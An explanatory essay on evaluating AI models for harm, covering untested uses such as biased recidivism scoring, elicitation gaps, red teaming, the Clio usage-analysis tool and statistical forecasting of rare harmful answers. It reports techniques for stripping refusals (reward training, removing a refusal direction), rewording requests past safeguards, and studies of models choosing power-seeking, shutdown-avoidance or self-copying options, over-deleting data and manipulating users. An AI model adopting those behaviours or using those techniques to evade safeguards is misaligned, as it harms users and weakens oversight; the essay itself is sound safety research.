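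Cyber skill may not have spread as quickly. According to Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 (2026), the model matched or exceeded Mythos 5 on the company's cyber tests and substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all of the tests reported, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Mythos 5.1 may be more capable overall. But if its general score is close to Opus 5's, a single index would not have shown the large difference in cyber skill, which was what had caused the alarm.

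## Harm in uses that nobody thought to test

Developers were already testing models for cyberattack skill when Claude Mythos Preview arrived, so the surprise was mostly about timing. Ganguli's remark concerned an earlier difficulty, which is knowing what kind of application to test in the first place. The reasoning behind it is short:

1. A general-purpose model accepts any input, so people can try it on anything they can describe.
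2. A test covers only the uses that somebody listed.
3. Therefore some harmful uses go untested.

Companies can try to make the first premise false by building a model into a product with a narrow purpose. The game *AI Dungeon* was such a product until its players got it to discuss any topic, which Ganguli and colleagues describe as "general backdoor access to GPT-3". Nick Walton, the game's creator, noticed in 2020 that people were using it to find out what GPT-3 could do in general. Companies can also add filters that block certain subjects, but someone has to list those subjects, so the second premise applies to filters too.

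Developers of ordinary software write a specification and test the program against it. A general-purpose model has no such specification, as *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* points out, and checking that it behaves well on every input is no longer feasible. Tests can still provide information about uses they don't cover. Ho and colleagues summarised models' results on dozens of benchmarks fairly well with a single number. A developer who knows that number can guess how skilled a model will be at many untested tasks, but can infer little about whether it will be biased or reckless.

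The conclusion also goes further than the premises, which establish only that some uses go untested. Most of those uses are probably harmless, and showing that some are harmful requires an actual case.

### Predicting who will reoffend

In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues looked for an example of such harm and chose recidivism prediction, which means estimating whether a defendant will commit another crime. It was not yet a normal use for language models, and the team believes it should never become one. COMPAS, a proprietary algorithm, makes such predictions from 137 facts about a defendant, which don't include race. The news organisation ProPublica had published COMPAS scores for more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and records of who later reoffended. It had found the scores inaccurate and racially biased.

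The team turned each record into a short paragraph giving the defendant's sex, age, current charge and criminal history, then asked the model whether the person would commit another crime within two years. The wording came from an earlier experiment in which people with little or no experience of criminal justice made the same predictions, with inaccuracies and racial biases similar to those of COMPAS. Each prompt also included 50 example cases with answers. The team compared the probabilities the model gave to "Yes" and "No", and ran the experiment with and without the defendant's race in the prompt.

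The measure of bias was the false positive rate for Black defendants divided by the rate for white defendants. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the false positive rate is the share that the system predicted would reoffend. A ratio of 1 means the system makes this mistake at the same rate for both groups.

| System | Accuracy | Ratio of false positive rates, Black to white |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 66% | 1.92 |
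| Language model with 52 billion parameters, race left out | 63% | 1.5 |
| The same model, race included | 63% | 2.21 |

With race included, the model was less even-handed than COMPAS on this measure. But its false positive rates were lower for both groups, at 30% for Black defendants and 12.6% for white defendants, compared with 45% and 24% for COMPAS. Dividing 30 by 12.6 gives 2.4, so one of the model's published figures is probably a misprint. The model's overall accuracy was slightly lower than that of COMPAS, so it must have missed more of the people who did reoffend.

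This harmful use was easy to miss because nothing in the models' development pointed to it. Nobody had trained them to score defendants. Accuracy rose gradually with model size, and the false positive ratio began to climb at about 12 billion parameters, also smoothly. A developer watching the training loss would have seen only improvement, and a detector of sudden jumps would have found nothing. Yet anyone who could write a paragraph and paste in 50 examples could use the models to score defendants. Ganguli and colleagues stress that the ability to do the task at all was new, and that many people consider the task harmful even apart from the racial bias.

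Another common measure of fairness, the ratio of accuracies for Black and white defendants, showed no clear trend with model size, and no algorithm can satisfy every such measure at once. The arrest data also contain errors and biases. More importantly, the team knew where to look because ProPublica had already exposed the problem in other software. The experiment shows that a harmful use can develop unnoticed in a language model, but not that researchers can find such uses without a hint. Records of harm from older automated systems may be an easy source of hints.

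Toxicity, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language, also rose smoothly with model size. The team had models of several sizes continue 1,000 passages from the internet, half of them toxic, 25 times each. An automatic detector rated the larger models' continuations more toxic, even after the team adjusted for the toxicity of the passages. Such detectors can be biased against some minority groups, and it is unclear how much of the increase a reader would notice.

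The abrupt rise in social bias that Ganguli described to Quanta Magazine appeared on BBQ, a set of questions about people from different social groups. Telling the model not to rely on stereotypes reduced the bias, but this helps only developers who already know about it. Because instructions can change the bias, testing a model without a product's prompt may not predict how the product behaves. If two companies built recruitment tools on the same model and only one included that instruction in its prompt, the tools could treat applicants differently.

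### Missing a skill that is on the list

A developer can test for a dangerous skill and still miss it. A test score reflects what a model did with one prompt, one set of tools and one amount of computation. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) explains that a latent capability, which the model has but doesn't show, can look the same as an absent one. But someone may be able to bring it out with little data and computing power. The elicitation gap is the difference between the score a developer measures and the score a determined user could get from the same model.

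Repeated attempts are the simplest way to close the gap. Suppose a tester runs a model 12 times on a task and $c$ of the runs succeed. The chance that a random selection of $k$ of those runs contains at least one success is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{12-c}{k}\Big/\binom{12}{k}$$

With three successes, this gives a 25% chance of succeeding in one attempt and 84% in five. An attacker has the higher chance only if failed attempts have no consequences and success is easy to recognise. Both conditions hold for someone analysing a program on their own computer, but a login page that locks the account after several wrong passwords prevents further attempts.

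In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) studied how much an attacker could improve a model without outside help. They considered five changes: more attempts, more steps per attempt, prompts that the model rewrites after each failure, a better workflow around the model, and further training on its own successful solutions. With eight hours on a single high-end processor, they raised an open model's score on hacking exercises by more than 40% relative to its starting score. The test set had only 36 exercises, taken from a competition for high-school students, so the result is better evidence of how much an attacker can improve a model than of how dangerous that model is.

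More recent models can use much more computation. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, models solved about 8% of the cyber tasks only when they could use at least 10 million tokens per task. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' estimated time horizon at 80% success from about 2 hours to 14 hours. At AISI's earlier doubling time of 4.7 months, that sevenfold increase equals about 13 months of progress, nearly twice the 7 months by which Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend.

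A low token limit distorts the results because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI estimates that a task that takes a person a minute needs thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, including taking over a whole network. It also makes progress look slower than it is, since newer models make better use of extra tokens. For models released over the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at the higher limit.

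McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) checked other fields in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI bigger budgets than usual and let them submit up to 999 answers to each problem.

| Test | Usual limit and raised limit, in tokens | Gain from the raised limit | Gain from resubmitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million, 10 million | 11.7 points | 6.4 points |
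| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000, 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million, 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million, 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000, 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The gains from raising the token limit depend on the starting limit, which was already high for the two software tests. When AISI started from 1 million tokens instead, raising the limit to 10 million improved performance on those tests by about 25%. The mathematics result comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models.

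The gains from resubmitting need more caution, because a model got credit if any of its answers was right. On HealthBench, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. A patient who can't tell which answer is right would not benefit. An attacker can usually see whether an exploit has worked, so extra computation may favour attackers in cybersecurity. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that models solved more hacking exercises when given more computation, but did not meaningfully improve on a defensive exercise.

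Fine-tuning and tools can further change how harmful a model is. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as possible before OpenAI published it for anyone to download. They first used reinforcement learning to reward it for complying with harmful requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, and the model kept its general abilities. The released version had scored 0 on one biology test because it refused to answer, so that score did not measure its knowledge.

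After further training on biology with a web browser, the model scored higher on many tests, but it still fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. Taking the most common answer from several independent copies, which sometimes helps on multiple-choice questions, made no difference here. No single technique works for every skill, so a tester who tries only one may misjudge what a model can do.

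A developer can't try every technique on every listed skill, but they can plot the score against the amount of computation. If the score was still rising when the test stopped, it is a lower bound on the model's ability.

### Working back from a feared harm

Better elicitation doesn't reveal harm in a use that is missing from the list of uses to test. Threat modelling is one way to build that list. An analyst starts with a feared outcome, then asks who might cause it, what resources they would have, and which steps they would need to complete. The analyst then identifies which of those steps a model could make easier, and the tests cover those.

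In the gpt-oss study, for example, the feared outcome was that people without expertise would use a model to create known biological threats. Wallace and colleagues imagined an adversary with technical skill and a computing budget of millions of dollars, who could retrain an existing model but not build one from scratch. They played that adversary, using OpenAI's own training methods, and tested the retrained model on tasks that stand in for parts of creating a biological threat. They also compared it with models that anyone could already download, since a company can't recall a model once people have copies.

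After harmful training, gpt-oss scored below OpenAI's o3 on nearly all the company's own biology tests, and o3 was itself below the level that OpenAI calls High capability. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers concluded that even the retrained model did not reach that level in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish gpt-oss. The comparison with rival models was conservative because the team probably underestimated them by not giving them the same harmful training.

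Threat modelling works best for harms that are severe and easy to imagine, which is why developers listed cyberattacks as a risk years before Mythos Preview. But OpenAI's framework tracked three categories (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement), and a biased tool for scoring defendants fits none of them. An analyst who starts with an adversary will also tend to overlook accidents.

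### Red teaming by people and by models

Red teamers can start by talking to the model, giving it odd instructions and following up whatever looks wrong. Ganguli told Quanta Magazine that his team spent "a lot of time just chatting with our models", and that this was where a good intuition about trust began. People are good at noticing strange answers even when they aren't looking for a particular fault. This is how people discovered that capable models could miscount the letter "r" in "strawberry", which no benchmark had tested for.

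Testers can miss harms because they try only what occurs to them and are few compared with a model's eventual users. In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer. The company had mapped the risks and red-teamed the system beforehand, but *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges that nobody could have anticipated every way the system might fail.

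Models can do some of this work on a larger scale. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), a system called AutoElicit varies the wording of harmless tasks to find ordinary requests that lead computer-operating agents to cause harm the user did not ask for. It found 87 such variations for a Claude Opus model and 437 for a Claude Haiku model. Another automated step grouped them by what had gone wrong, into 13 broad clusters for Opus and 29 for Haiku.

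Agents repeatedly deleted far too much when a user vaguely asked them to clean something up. They did not reliably protect data or limit their changes to what the task needed unless the user told them to. A threat model built around attackers would probably have missed these failures, because the user is the victim. The counts show which kinds of wording cause trouble, but not how often ordinary users would write them. The search also stays close to the tasks it is given, so it is more likely to find new failures in file management than a new use such as predicting recidivism.

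### Automated search for unlisted skills

*Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) introduces a system that also invents the tasks. One model, called the scientist, tries to find out what another model, the subject, can and can't do.

1. The scientist sees a random sample of tasks from an archive, which starts with a few trivial ones such as repeating a greeting.
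2. It proposes a new family of tasks and writes the program code that will set and mark them.
3. It compares the proposal with the most similar tasks in the archive and discards it unless it is "interestingly new".
4. The subject attempts the task several times. The system records consistent success as a capability and consistent failure as a weakness, then adds the task to the archive.

With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks in 25 groups, including puzzles, programming and legal interpretation, at a cost of about ten cents each. GPT-4o solved a new logic riddle with 17 clues, but it failed at a task that a child could do. When asked to reverse a sentence, capitalise each word and change "dog" to "cat", it did not replace "dog".

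Human reviewers considered 92% of the tasks clear and valid. They also mostly agreed with the automatic marking, which had an F1 score of 0.86 out of 1 (a measure that penalizes both wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers). The marking was slightly too generous and was less reliable on very difficult tasks. One task asks for the shape of an object from its front, side and top views. Read literally, the front view makes the object 7 units tall and the side view makes it 5, so no object fits, yet the paper showcases GPT-4o's answer as surprisingly good reasoning.

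The search was also far from complete. Overall, 27% of proposals passed the test for novelty, and the share was still around 20% at the end. Even a share of zero would show only that the scientist could no longer propose new tasks. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the scientist instead, and GPT-4o still the subject, the search found 2,873 new tasks in 46 groups, many of them in unusual combinations of fields. Lu and colleagues suggest using several scientists together for this reason.

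Earlier automated red teaming looked for new attacks within known categories of harm, whereas this method can find a skill that nobody had listed. But it doesn't identify which skills are dangerous, so somebody still has to read hundreds of puzzles and legal exercises and realise that one of them could hurt people. The method might well propose the task of predicting from a short description whether a defendant will reoffend. Discovering the racial bias would also require real records of who reoffended, and a reason to compare the errors for Black and white defendants.

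The experiments covered only single text exchanges, with no tools and little elicitation beyond asking the model to reason step by step. A model that did poorly on a task may therefore be more capable than its results show, which would be another case of the elicitation gap. The experiments also did not search for skills that take hours of work on a computer, like those that made Mythos Preview a concern.

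### Learning from real conversations

Users try more things than any team or program can invent. Ganguli told Quanta Magazine in 2023 that Anthropic was studying how people used its systems. *Clio*, which he co-wrote, describes the tool the company built for this. Having people read millions of private conversations would be impractical and intrusive, so the tool uses models to read them.

Clio first uses a model to summarise each conversation and note features such as its topic and language. It then converts the summaries into lists of numbers, which are similar when the topics are similar, and uses them to group the summaries. A model names and describes each group without private details, and Clio arranges the groups into a hierarchy that analysts can explore. Analysts see only groups with enough different users to protect individuals, although Anthropic lifts this protection for a few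 authorised staff who investigate abuse. In a test on 19,476 invented conversations, Clio assigned 94% to the right category. Processing 100,000 conversations costs about $49.

In one of the groups, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts belonged to a coordinated spam operation, and the company removed them. A test before release could hardly have found this, because the harm lay in the pattern across accounts. Clio also exposed faults in Anthropic's automatic safety filters, which flagged the combat statistics of *Dungeons & Dragons* monsters as harmful and often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

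Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can miss a single case of extreme misuse, because it looks for patterns across many conversations and one case may never form a group. (Estimating how often a known kind of query will produce a rare harmful answer is a separate statistical problem.) Clio also can't establish what a user intended or what they did after the conversation, and a harm it doesn't find may still exist.

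Later studies have used Clio to look for particular harms. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations for signs that Claude might distort a user's beliefs, replace their moral judgement or take over personal decisions. In some conversations, Claude confirmed elaborate beliefs about persecution. In others, it wrote all of a user's messages to a romantic partner and specified how many hours to wait before replying. The most common severe problem was the potential for distorted beliefs, which occurred at a severe level in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. If the rate were one in 2,000, a service with 10 million conversations a day would have 5,000 such conversations daily.

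Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for these harms, so a developer who waited for complaints would have concluded that people were happy. Some users expressed regret after sending messages that Claude had written for them. Among conversations with user feedback, the problem appeared to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, but the mix of people who leave feedback may have changed.

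Sharma and colleagues had to define these harms before they could measure them, so Ganguli's requirement of having a case in mind also applies to studies of real use. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) applies Clio to 249,834 conversations and sorts them by features that researchers chose, such as how critical the task was and how politely people behaved. Clio can group conversations by topic without such guidance, but an analyst still has to recognise that a group such as "assess background information about individuals" is worth examining.

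All these studies begin after release, when people may already have suffered the harm. Their findings can become tests for the next model, and a developer can also replay real conversations from an old model on a new one before releasing it. But people soon stop asking a model for things it can't do, so records of how they used the old model will contain few of the requests that only the new one can fulfil.

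## Estimating rare harmful answers from a small test

Before a release, a developer has to judge how often a known fault will occur from a test that is tiny compared with real use. A safety test may contain a thousand queries, while ChatGPT reportedly receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day, a figure cited by Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. If each query has the same independent chance $\varepsilon$ of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer in $n$ queries is

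$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^n \approx 1-e^{-n\varepsilon}$$

A test of 1,000 queries has a 0.1% chance of triggering the one-in-a-million fault from the first section. The chance rises to 63% with a million queries, and a failure is practically certain with ten million.

A test that finds no harmful answers also does not rule out much higher rates. If 1,000 queries produce none, the true rate could be as high as 0.3% at the 95% confidence level, which would mean 7.5 million harmful answers a day in a service that handles 2.5 billion queries a day. To rule out a rate above one in a million at the same confidence level, a developer would need about 3 million test queries with no harmful answers, and would have to repeat the test for every kind of harm and every new version of the model.

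### Elicitation probability

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) shows how to get more information out of a small test. A model picks each token at random according to the probabilities it has calculated, so the same query can get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. A query's elicitation probability $p$ is the chance that a single sampled answer shows the behaviour in question. A thousand queries may all get harmless answers even though their values of $p$ range from one in a billion to one in a hundred, and the highest values show how close the model came to giving a harmful one.

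For $n$ queries with elicitation probabilities $p_1, \ldots, p_n$, Jones and colleagues define three measures of risk:

- Worst-query risk is the largest of the $p_i$.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose $p$ is above a chosen threshold $\tau$, such as 0.5. These queries produce the behaviour routinely.
- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful answer when people ask each query once, $1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$.

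The same model can score very differently on these measures. If 100,000 queries each have $p = 0.00001$, the worst-query risk is negligible and the behaviour frequency is zero, but the aggregate risk is 63%. If one query has $p = 0.9$ and all the others have $p = 0$, the aggregate risk is 90%, and anyone who finds that query can use it again. A developer could block that query with a filter, but blocking individual queries would barely help in the first case, where the risk is spread evenly across all of them.

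### Extending a line through the ten highest scores

A small test contains few of the queries with the highest elicitation probability $p$, and those queries often account for most of the risk. Let $Q_p(n)$ be the value of $p$ that one query in $n$ exceeds. A test of 1,000 queries gives a fair estimate of $Q_p(100)$ and a rough one of $Q_p(1{,}000)$, but $Q_p(100{,}000)$ requires extrapolation. Jones and colleagues extrapolate with a procedure they call the Gumbel-tail method.

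1. Measure $p$ for each of the $m$ test queries.
2. Convert each $p$ to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$. The score rises with $p$ and spreads out the small values, so that 0.001 becomes $-1.93$, 0.01 becomes $-1.53$ and 0.5 becomes 0.37.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, estimate $S(\psi)$, the share of all queries that would score higher. For the $i$-th highest score this is about $i/(m+1)$.
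4. Fit a straight line to these ten points by least squares, $\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b$. The slope $a$ is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores.
5. Extend the line to the number of queries expected after release.

For the last step, let $Q_\psi(n)$ be the score that one query in $n$ exceeds. By definition $S(Q_\psi(n)) = 1/n$, so

$$-\ln n = a\,Q_\psi(n) + b \quad\Longrightarrow\quad Q_\psi(n) = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}$$

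The formula printed by Jones and colleagues has $\ln n - b$ in the numerator, which doesn't follow from their preceding line. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give it with the plus sign. Converting the score back to a probability gives

$$-\ln Q_p(n) = e^{-Q_\psi(n)} = e^{b/a}\,n^{1/a}$$

Since $a$ is negative, every tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks $-\ln p$ by the same factor. Suppose that in a test, the top 1-in-100 query has $p = 0.001$ and the top 1-in-1,000 query has $p = 0.01$. Then $-\ln p$ falls from 6.91 to 4.61, two thirds of its earlier value. If the line holds, each further tenfold increase will multiply $-\ln p$ by two thirds again.

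| One query in | $-\ln p$ | $p$ | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.91 | 0.001 | Test |
| 1,000 | 4.61 | 0.01 | Test |
| 10,000 | 3.07 | 0.05 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.05 | 0.13 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1.36 | 0.26 | Forecast |

A developer who saw no query above 1% in the test would therefore expect a release with 100,000 queries to include one that produces a harmful answer about 13% of the time. (With the misprinted sign, the forecast would have been 99%.) The same line gives the behaviour frequency, which is about one query in 47 million, the point where $-\ln p$ falls to 0.69 and the probability reaches 0.5. To estimate aggregate risk, Jones and colleagues simulate a release by drawing elicitation probabilities at random, using the test results for ordinary queries and the line for the rarest ones.

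The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many random values. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the maximum approaches one of three shapes. One, the Gumbel distribution, has a tail that shrinks exponentially, $S(\psi) \approx e^{-(\psi-\mu)/\beta}$, and taking logarithms gives a line with $a = -1/\beta$ and $b = \mu/\beta$. It is less clear why the scores should follow this shape rather than one of the other two. Jones and colleagues offer an analogy with scaling laws, in which loss falls as a power of computation. Searching for the worst of $n$ queries is also a kind of optimisation, so the error $-\ln p$ might fall as a power of $n$. The analogy is a reason to try the method, but the evidence for the method comes from experiments.

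The forecast is sensitive to the few highest-scoring queries. If the top 1-in-1,000 query in the example had $p = 0.005$ instead of 0.01, the forecast for 1 in 100,000 would be 4%. If it had $p = 0.02$, the forecast would be 29%. Using ten points instead of two helps, but the ten highest scores in a small test still depend a lot on chance.

### Results on Claude models from 2024

For the main experiment, Jones and colleagues chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to be helpful without refusing wrote 100,000 queries about each one. The team then used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 queries for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their two base models. To save computation, they measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which a model can calculate without generating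 answers.

They compared the method with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the test scores and estimates the extremes from that curve.

| Worst-query risk | Gumbel-tail method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Equivalent factor | about 50 | about 250 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

The Gumbel-tail forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If that figure and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than three powers of ten on average. The forecasts' average error fell from 2.0 powers of ten with 100 test queries to 1.3 with 1,000. The baseline hardly improved, because it fits a bell curve mostly to ordinary queries, and adding more of those gives little information about the extremes.

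The advantage over the baseline was greater for behaviour frequency. The team measured the probability of a key word in the harmful sentence, and made forecasts only where queries above the threshold were so rare that the test was not expected to contain one. The average error was about 0.8 powers of ten, or a factor of six, compared with more than three powers of ten for the baseline. For aggregate risk, with tests of 1,000 queries and releases of up to 500,000, the errors were 1.3 powers of ten for the method and 2.5 for the baseline.

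One fixed sentence is a poor measure of harm, because a model can give the same instructions in many other words. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team sampled 100 to 500 answers per query and counted those that contained the key word anywhere. Forecasts for up to 10,000 queries were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. When no test query had reached $p = 0.5$ but a later one did, the method predicted this 75% of the time. That is encouraging, but a developer would also want to know how often the method wrongly predicts that a query will reach $p = 0.5$.

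Jones and colleagues also applied the method to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's propensity to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. They generated about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a company uses to turn a general model into a product, for fields such as sales, medicine and education. Under each prompt, the model answered multiple-choice questions in which one option was to do one of these things. The elicitation probability was the chance that the model chose that option.

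Across these three kinds of behaviour, forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. On questions where no system prompt in the test had pushed the probability above 0.5, the errors were 0.14 for the forecasts and 0.18 for the baseline, so the advantage was smaller where a forecast would be most useful. Forecasts of the share of system prompts that would make the model choose the bad option were off by about one order of magnitude on average, compared with four for the baseline. When the team combined ten questions into one measure, the two methods did about equally well. A model's choice between two written options may differ from what it does when it has real tools.

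This experiment comes close to Ganguli's original remark because each system prompt represents a different application. A developer could use the method to estimate that, say, one application in 50,000 will make a model seek power, but not to identify which one.

### Errors in the dangerous direction

An average error in powers of ten treats a forecast that is ten times too low like one that is ten times too high. For safety, the low one is usually worse, because it encourages a developer to release a model that will fail. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, study scores that take this into account. One existing score, the Itakura–Saito loss, is

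$$r - 1 - \ln r, \qquad r = \frac{\text{true probability}}{\text{estimated probability}}$$

The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low ($r = 10$) and 1.4 for an estimate ten times too high ($r = 0.1$). An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, which makes methods that sometimes return zero impossible to compare, so Parulekar and Liu designed an adjustable score that stays finite. In their experiments on very small models, the choice of score changed which method ranked first. A method that tended to overestimate ranked first when the score penalized underestimates more heavily, and a less biased method usually ranked first when it penalized both errors about equally.

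By this standard the Gumbel-tail method errs on the better side, since about two thirds of its forecasts of misuse were not too low. But Jones and colleagues found that the overestimate grows as the forecast extends further, so a developer can't treat it as a fixed safety margin.

### Sampling from a deliberately unsafe model

The method needs a value of $p$ for every test query, and measuring a small $p$ by repeating the query takes a lot of compute. In April 2026, Angell, Singhal and colleagues published a method that takes less compute in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They first showed that checking one answer per request can miss harmful answers. They gave five open models 313 harmful requests, without trying to get around the safeguards. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most likely answer to each request, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. After 10,000 random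 samples per request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%.

Their technique is importance sampling. Instead of waiting for the real model to produce a rare harmful answer, they sample from an altered version that produces such answers often, then correct for the alteration. If $x_1, \ldots, x_k$ are answers from the unsafe model $q$, and $h(x)$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the estimate for the real model is

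$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p_{\text{real}}(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Suppose that 250 of 500 answers from the unsafe model are harmful, and that the real model is 5,000 times less likely to give each of them. The estimated rate of harmful answers from the real model is $250 \times 0.0002 / 500$, or one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 samples from the real model would have only a 5% chance of containing a harmful answer.

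Angell and colleagues made the unsafe version by comparing the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, finding a direction associated with refusing, and partly removing it. This needs no training. The altered model must stay close to the original, because otherwise a few answers can carry enormous weights and make the estimate unreliable. They therefore blended the two models' token probabilities, or let the unsafe model write only the opening of an answer before the original took over. They chose the settings with an automatic search on a tenth of the requests.

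The method matched the estimates from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. It also worked for flattery and invented facts in answers to harmless questions, though with only 20 questions for each.

The method's accuracy is mostly unknown for rates below one in 10,000. The team checked it against 10,000 ordinary samples per request, in which a one-in-10,000 event turns up once on average, but they still list some estimates as low as five in a trillion. A model also classifies the answers as harmful or harmless, and its errors can distort the estimates. If it wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, a true rate of one in a million will look about a hundred times higher. The method also requires access to the tested model's internals, so developers can use it on their own models, but outsiders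 can use it only on open ones.

Two later methods try to go further:

- Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, train the unsafe version by adjusting the model's weights, with a penalty that keeps it from fixating on a few ways of failing. For events rarer than one in 10 million, this was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the cost of training. To have true values to compare with, they used events such as the appearance of one particular token. Confirming a probability of one in a billion to within 10% by plain sampling would take about 100 billion answers.
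- Liu and colleagues avoid building an unsafe model. They let the original model write many answers at once and pause it at intervals. They then copy the unfinished answers that seem to be heading towards harm and drop some of the others, adjusting each one's weight so that the final estimate is unbiased.

### Forecasts for unseen queries

Reliable estimates of $p$ also show that it depends heavily on wording. Angell and colleagues had Grok 3 write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, none of them meant to defeat the safeguards. Rewording often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several powers of ten. In one case, with Microsoft's Phi-4, it rose from about one in a million to 19%. A test that uses only one wording of each request can therefore miss most of the danger.

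They then tested whether some of the 7,725 paraphrases could predict the risk from the rest. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of test queries with $p$ no higher than $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new queries will exceed $\tau$ is

$$1 - F(\tau)^n$$

If one test query in 1,000 exceeds the threshold, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 new queries will too. Estimates based on 30% of the paraphrases accurately predicted the risk from the other 70%.

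This task is easier than the one Jones and colleagues attempted. Angell and colleagues used the measured distribution without extending its tail, so if no test query exceeds $\tau$, then $F(\tau) = 1$ and the forecast is zero for any number of new queries. The unseen set was also only a little over twice the size of the test set, and a random split would leave paraphrases of nearly every request in both sets. An obvious next step, which Angell and colleagues suggest but did not test, is to measure $p$ with importance sampling and then extrapolate with the Gumbel-tail method.

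### When real queries differ from the test

Both forecasts assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. Even when they do, a small test can miss a rare kind of query. Schwarzer and Niekum give the example of a dangerous kind that makes up one in 100 million queries. A test of a million queries would probably contain none, while a release with ten billion would contain about a hundred. The ten highest test scores would then all come from ordinary queries, and the line through them would carry no information about the dangerous kind.

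Something similar seems to happen with real users. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and scored each by the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The Gumbel-tail forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models they tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one of the worse cases, it was too low by a factor of about 60, even though the release was only about eight times the size of the test. In a separate analysis of one of these models on a broader set of flagged prompts, the forecasts were too low on average with 1,000 test prompts and too high with 25,000, so a fixed correction would not have worked for both.

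It is also not enough to check that test queries resemble real ones overall. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical by common statistical measures and still differ by any amount in the tail. A handful of unusual queries among billions can determine the worst case while hardly changing the average.

Attackers make the assumption even less plausible. The simulated attackers in Jones and colleagues' experiments did not adapt their queries to the model's other answers. A real attacker who gets a refusal will reword the request, keep whatever came closest to working, and try again. In a sample of 100 requests, Angell and colleagues found that 11% of the originals drew at least one harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B in 100 attempts, compared with 61% of the most dangerous paraphrases.

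A developer can partly allow for this. If high-scoring queries are at most $\rho$ times as common in real use as in the test, Schwarzer and Niekum's analysis supports making the forecast for $\rho n$ queries instead of $n$. In the worked example, if attackers make such queries a hundred times as common as in the test, the developer should replace the forecast for 100,000 queries with the one for ten million, where $p$ is 40% instead of 13%. But the developer has to guess $\rho$, and if attackers invent a technique that never occurs in the test, no finite value is large enough.

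Schwarzer and Niekum also tried to make the forecast accurate by changing the model. They fine-tuned small models on simulated releases, with the forecast's error as the training loss. In a game where the model has to keep a password secret, this cut the squared error by a factor of about 60. A gentler version, designed to change the model as little as possible, cut it by a factor of about three on the toxic WildChat prompts. The method can prepare a model for a shift that the developer can already sample, but they did not test it on an unanticipated shift.

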